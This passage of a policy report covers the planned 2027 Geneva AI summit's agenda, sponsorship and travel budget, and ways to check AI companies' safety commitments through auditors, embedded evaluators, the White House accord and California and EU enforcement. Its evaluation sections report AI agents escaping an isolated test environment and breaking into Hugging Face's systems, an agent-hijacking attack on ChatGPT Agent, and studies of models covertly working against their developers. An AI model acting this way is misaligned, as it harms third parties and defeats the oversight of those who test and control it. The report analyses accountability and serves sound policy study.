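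UVEK (Rösti's department) and EDA (the foreign ministry) give more detail in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal drafts that the government released under freedom-of-information rules. The drafts date from 2025, and officials may have changed the terms since. They describe a week of events for more than 10,000 people around a two-day, invitation-only core summit. The catering budget is based on about 2,200 guests.

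The host wants ministers to attend rather than heads of government. Rösti has said that this will make the discussions more concrete, according to cash.ch (2026). It also saves several million francs in security and protocol, according to the drafts. This could help outsiders, since a minister responsible for AI is more likely than a president to stay for a discussion of wording.

#### The agenda

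Outsiders have had early chances to suggest topics. By December 2025, officials had received more than 80 responses from other government departments and through the Plateforme Tripartite, a consultation forum open to anyone. In April 2026, the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace held a launch workshop at the government's invitation, with 40 participants from government, business, academia and civil society (ICT4Peace, 2026). An online call brought in another 55 submissions, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications has since announced Road to Geneva, a series of preparatory events and consultations open to all four groups.

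This consultation began before the government had settled its priorities, unlike Britain's before Bletchley. ICT4Peace collected the contributions under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not attribute it. The rule encourages frankness, but it means nobody can tell whether the proposals that survive came from companies or from campaigners. Officials could keep the names confidential and still publish how many submissions came from each group, what each group asked for and which ideas officials adopted. This would take a few weeks, since there were fewer than 200 submissions.

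There is still time to influence the agenda. On 5 October 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said his government was still refining the summit's thematic focus (The Tribune, *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

The most important seats may be in the working groups. Under the drafts, about five groups would prepare declarations or agreements before the ministers arrive. The drafts budget 75,000 francs, or about 15,000 per group, for each to meet once in Geneva. Officials had yet to define the groups. Outsiders would have a better way to influence the text than at any earlier summit if each of the four groups of participants nominated its own members, and the working groups published their draft declarations or agreements and recorded dissents. If the host picks the members and keeps those drafts private, decisions in Geneva will be made behind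 closed doors while the panels are open, as in New Delhi.

#### Sponsors

The plans depend partly on private money. When the Swiss Federal Council decided in June 2025 to bid for the summit, it expected to spend nothing beyond existing budgets and to raise the rest from third parties and sponsors. That left a gap of about 2 million francs in a budget of 5.4 million. By December, officials had promises of 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations, civil-society institutions and universities. The drafts offered benefits to sponsors.

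| Tier | Minimum payment (francs) | Invitations to the core summit | Place in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 250,000 | 6 | A panel seat in the official programme, and the option of a side event |
| Silver | 75,000 | 4 | The option of a side event |
| Bronze | 25,000 | 2 | None |
| Light | 5,000 | 1 | None |

Gold sponsors would also get two places at a dinner for senior executives. In August 2026 the government promised that financial contributions would not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. A panel seat does not let a sponsor choose the topic or edit the declaration, so the sponsorship offer and the promise can be read as consistent. But the audience will judge what the summit is about partly by who speaks in the official programme, and campaigners have no comparable right to a seat.

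Some safeguards exist. Officials required sponsors to have a link to Switzerland, promised to treat them equally and approached Swiss organisations first, which makes it less likely that the leading American developers will pay for the event. However, the June 2025 paper lists IBM, a signatory of the Seoul commitments, among companies that had expressed interest in taking part, although talks about money had not begun. The government could remove most of the doubt by publishing each sponsor's payment and benefits, and by selling logos and exhibition stands but not panel seats. It might lose some gold sponsors. That would matter because eight of them at the minimum price would cover the whole 2 million franc gap, and the summit's budget is much smaller than Britain's, which officials put at about 43 million francs.

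#### Who can afford to come

The December draft set aside 30,000 francs for visa coordination and invitation letters, and another 30,000 for the expenses of important outside speakers and panellists. It had no separate line for civil-society travel. At an assumed 2,500 francs per trip to Geneva, the second sum would pay for 12 people. The draft also allowed 100,000 francs for a lounge for leaders and VIPs. The total budget has since grown, so the travel money may have too.

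Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who works on the summit, said in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that Switzerland would help communities with fewer resources find their way through the many forums on AI. That would help a small organisation decide where to spend its time, but Hickok and colleagues' fear about attendance will still come true unless somebody pays for the flights.

#### Switzerland's own interests

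Rules about sponsors cannot remove the host's own conflict of interest. According to cash.ch, Rösti said in September 2026 that the government wanted above all to promote Switzerland's appeal to AI companies, and that progress in international cooperation came second. He favours minimal regulation and told Blick (2026) that too much could keep companies away. He wants companies to set their own standards for trustworthy AI. Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* reports that in July he suggested the industry introduce a certification system for companies with good practices.

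A certification scheme could be useful if an independent body ran it. The ecolabel study found that industry-run labels had weaker rules on audits and certification than those run by independent sponsors. A summit that launched an industry-run scheme would be helping companies check themselves.

Swiss companies also have a regular channel to the government. The business-backed association digitalswitzerland is coordinating a national AI action plan ahead of the summit, with Rösti's encouragement. Its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* describes the work as involving public, scientific and business actors, and does not mention civil society. The same officials will hear from the same companies about both the action plan and the summit declaration, although the two are separate.

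Members of all the groups in the lower house of the Swiss parliament have called for the summit to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, later wrote in inside-it.ch's *Parldigi direkt* that the government had overcome its initial hesitation and now recommended accepting their motion. He also wants an independent Swiss laboratory to test AI models. Members of parliament can question the minister and vote on his budget, so they have leverage over the host that invited campaigners lack.

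Rösti told Blick that he hoped for a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates. That would provide some of the continuity that Hickok and colleagues found missing. Ministers will probably adopt the declaration by consensus, so equal votes for academics and civil society are unlikely. But Switzerland could publish a draft in the spring of 2027, invite signed comments and print the dissents with the final text. It could do this without the consent of any company or other host, as long as people had enough time to read the draft before June.

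## Checking commitments after a summit

Finding out whether companies kept a summit commitment can take years, and how hard it is depends largely on the commitment's wording. A commitment is easiest to check if it specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, what evidence they must produce, who will examine that evidence, and what happens if they fail.

### Rewriting a vague promise

After scoring the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, targeted and open to public verification. A precise commitment states its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A targeted one gives different duties to companies in different lines of business. The White House had asked every signatory, including firms that mostly don't develop models, to protect its model weights. For public verification, the researchers wanted companies to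 report what they had done and what they would have done without the commitments.

The table shows one way to rewrite the vague White House commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams".

| Element | Possible wording | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each signatory that trains frontier models | Firms that only use other companies' models neither fail the test nor get credit for passing it |
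| Action | will give its head of safety written authority to delay any release by 30 days | Hiring a few more people no longer counts as "empowering" them |
| Date | by 31 December 2027, | Outsiders can say when a company is late |
| Evidence | and will publish the rule, with a yearly list of delays and of decisions to overrule them. | Silence becomes a breach |
| Checker | An evaluator whom the summit hosts choose will compare the list with internal records. | A false or incomplete list may come to light |
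| Consequence | If a company fails, the hosts will take its name off the commitment and publish the reason. | The company loses some of the credit it gained by signing |

A cynical company could still comply by appointing a head of safety who never delays anything. The last two rows also depend on the hosts still being interested a year later, and the summits have no secretariat to remind them.

Any commitment that companies can revise also needs a dated record of changes, with the reasons for each. Stelling and colleagues found that, without this record, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

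### Who could do the checking

| Checker | Access | Independence | Skill | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | Unreleased models, usually with the company's consent | Separate from companies, but answer to governments that want investment | High, including on secret security matters | Taxpayers |
| Hired auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the company can replace them | Strong on records and controls, uneven on AI models | The company |
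| Academic and non-profit evaluators | Public material, and internal systems by invitation | Stronger, unless they rely on company money or invitations | High on test methods, but teams are small | Mostly grants and donors |
| Civil-society trackers | Public documents | Usually free of company money, with priorities of their own | Good at comparing promises with published policies | Donors |
| Journalists | Public documents and leaks | Usually strong, but they drop a subject when it stops being news | Varies | Readers, advertisers and owners |

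Checkers can find much more when they have access to a system, including flaws they could not discover by reading the company's safety framework. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, successor to the American AI safety institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's staff found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. When they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

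Such access usually depends on the company's consent, and OpenAI's agreements with the American and British institutes are voluntary. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026 the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the European Commission had met the company four or five times without getting access.

People who check commitments also need enough time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they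 rated these agents' judgement as significantly worse than human researchers'.

Outsiders can notice when a company changes a promise. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the original had promised for level four. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one set thresholds for the fourth level. The policy's main version history had not noted the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it.

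Other promises leave no public evidence of whether they were kept. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to safety work, but only someone with its internal records could check whether it did this. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said the company had not kept the pledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then reaffirmed it, according to The Decoder's 2024 article *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

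### When the company chooses and pays the checker

An auditor hired by a company hopes for another contract. It can please its client without lying, by asking easy questions or accepting doubtful explanations. The company can also choose the most lenient firm from the start, so the conflict of interest exists even if every auditor is honest.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report could therefore put that business at risk as well as Accenture's audit fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant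 business with the companies they assess.

Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, since an unpaid evaluator still needs an invitation. But dependence on access does not always silence evaluators. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had issued in February and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's criticisms was that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models had too small a sample and badly framed questions.

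Better rules for hiring auditors can make their reports more truthful. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and re-measured a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they checked cut their pollution. A summit host could likewise charge every signatory a fee for a common fund and appoint the evaluators itself. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can assess a frontier model. Judging whether a model might deceive its developer is also much harder than measuring a chimney's emissions.

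### Secrets and trusted checkers

Companies have good reasons to keep some findings from the public. Publishing details of a flaw in a company's monitoring system would help attackers until somebody fixed it. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their rivals. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express, that companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. There are so few skilled evaluators that such a ban could leave some companies without one.

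The usual reply is that a trusted body can examine the secret evidence and publish its conclusions. METR has worked under two versions of this arrangement, and they differ in what a reader can rely on.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It had access to each company's most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they know that the report notes any important removal.

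That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The summary still criticized OpenAI's system, but readers could not tell how much more critical the full report was. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

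A trusted body can answer the argument from secrecy as long as it can say, without company control, what kind of information is missing and whether the omission matters. Commercial secrets are harder to handle than security holes because the details a company wants to hide from competitors can be the same ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A company drafted the one-page, voluntary accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the idea arose from a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg discussed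 concerns about AI regulation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at the dinner and later sent a draft to other executives. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing lunch but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor its models, including for unintended hacking
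- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board, which receives the auditor's reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord names the actors and outlines their actions. Its main weakness is the standard that auditors apply. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. Under the accord's four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board, but nobody is required to publish them.

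The signatories have since added dates. On 3 December they told the administration's AI task force that they would form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If a company names its auditor, outsiders will be able to check that it has hired one, but not how well the auditor does the job.

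A company that breaks the accord faces no set penalty. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and that nothing the government had released by October gave the task force a role in enforcing it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that officials had also been sceptical of the best-qualified evaluators because of ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose supporters want slower AI development.

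### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him and promised "employee-like access". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

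The terms that followed vary a good deal, even within one company.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
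| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Two reports, with limits on what it learns from staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

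METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Since October, six of its employees have had company laptops, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose or dismiss its inspector, Anthropic invited METR and has no legal obligation to let it stay.

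OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. The fourth, METR, is studying misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader study. OpenAI wrote the protocols with input from the assessors and linked the programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

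The assessors have much less access than OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

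Apollo won some useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi, includes extracts of these terms. Zvi welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

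Employees may also hesitate to tell outside evaluators about problems they notice. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, as CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The dismissals give other researchers reason to hesitate whichever account is right.

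If either company withdrew access or blocked a finding, the evaluators' main remedy would be to say so publicly. That could embarrass a company that had advertised their involvement, but it would not restore their access.

### From promises to law

A public promise can have legal consequences even if it wasn't written as a contract. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over its testing of dangerous models, including those that attacked Hugging Face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the company's safety and security promises deceptive, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified. One claim relies on a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, with penalties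 of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The other is that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim. If the first succeeds, companies may take more care over their promises or promise less.

California also has a law on safety frameworks, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish one that covers their internal use of models as well as public releases. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because companies still write their own frameworks, the risk of a fine gives them a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". Illinois has taken up regulating frontier developers in its own SB 315.

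The European Union relies less on a company's own wording. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach 3 per cent of annual sales. For a company that sells $20 billion a year, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

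On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can now evaluate a model itself, whereas in May it had to wait for an offer.

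The Commission still depends on others to find out what has gone wrong. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that her officials had learned of some from the press and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. Formal investigations of both companies could begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The companies may dispute whether the Act covers what happened inside a test, because it exempts some research.

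### Did the promises prepare these laws or delay them?

The argument that voluntary commitments prepared the way for regulation is strongest in California and in the details of the EU's rules. SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both build on safety frameworks that companies had first written voluntarily, so companies could hardly claim that they were impossible to write. Companies also said they intended to follow the 2023 White House commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. But the summit promises cannot have started the EU's AI Act itself, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, three years before the Seoul summit.

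Stelling and colleagues judged companies' current safety frameworks better suited to improving a company's own methods than to holding it to account. A law that adopts these frameworks will have the same vague thresholds unless it sets firmer ones. The EU Code only partly avoids this problem, because it names four risks that developers must assess but lets each company define how much risk it will accept.

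Delayed regulation is more plausible in Washington, where the 2023 commitments have not led to a federal law that replaces them. Eastland's report for Bloomberg describes the 2026 accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules amid growing public concern. In a Quinnipiac poll at the time, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and can now point to the accord as an alternative.

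The companies did not necessarily want to prevent a law. Some industry leaders had asked Washington for regulation that autumn, and the accord says "it may make sense to codify" its steps later. Congress might have done nothing anyway. The administration's task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has said it will consider what Congress could do. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force's report is due within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. That deadline falls at the start of February 2027, just after the companies' own deadlines. By then the task force should know whether all six signatories have hired an auditor, and it could recommend a law requiring the auditor's findings to be made public.
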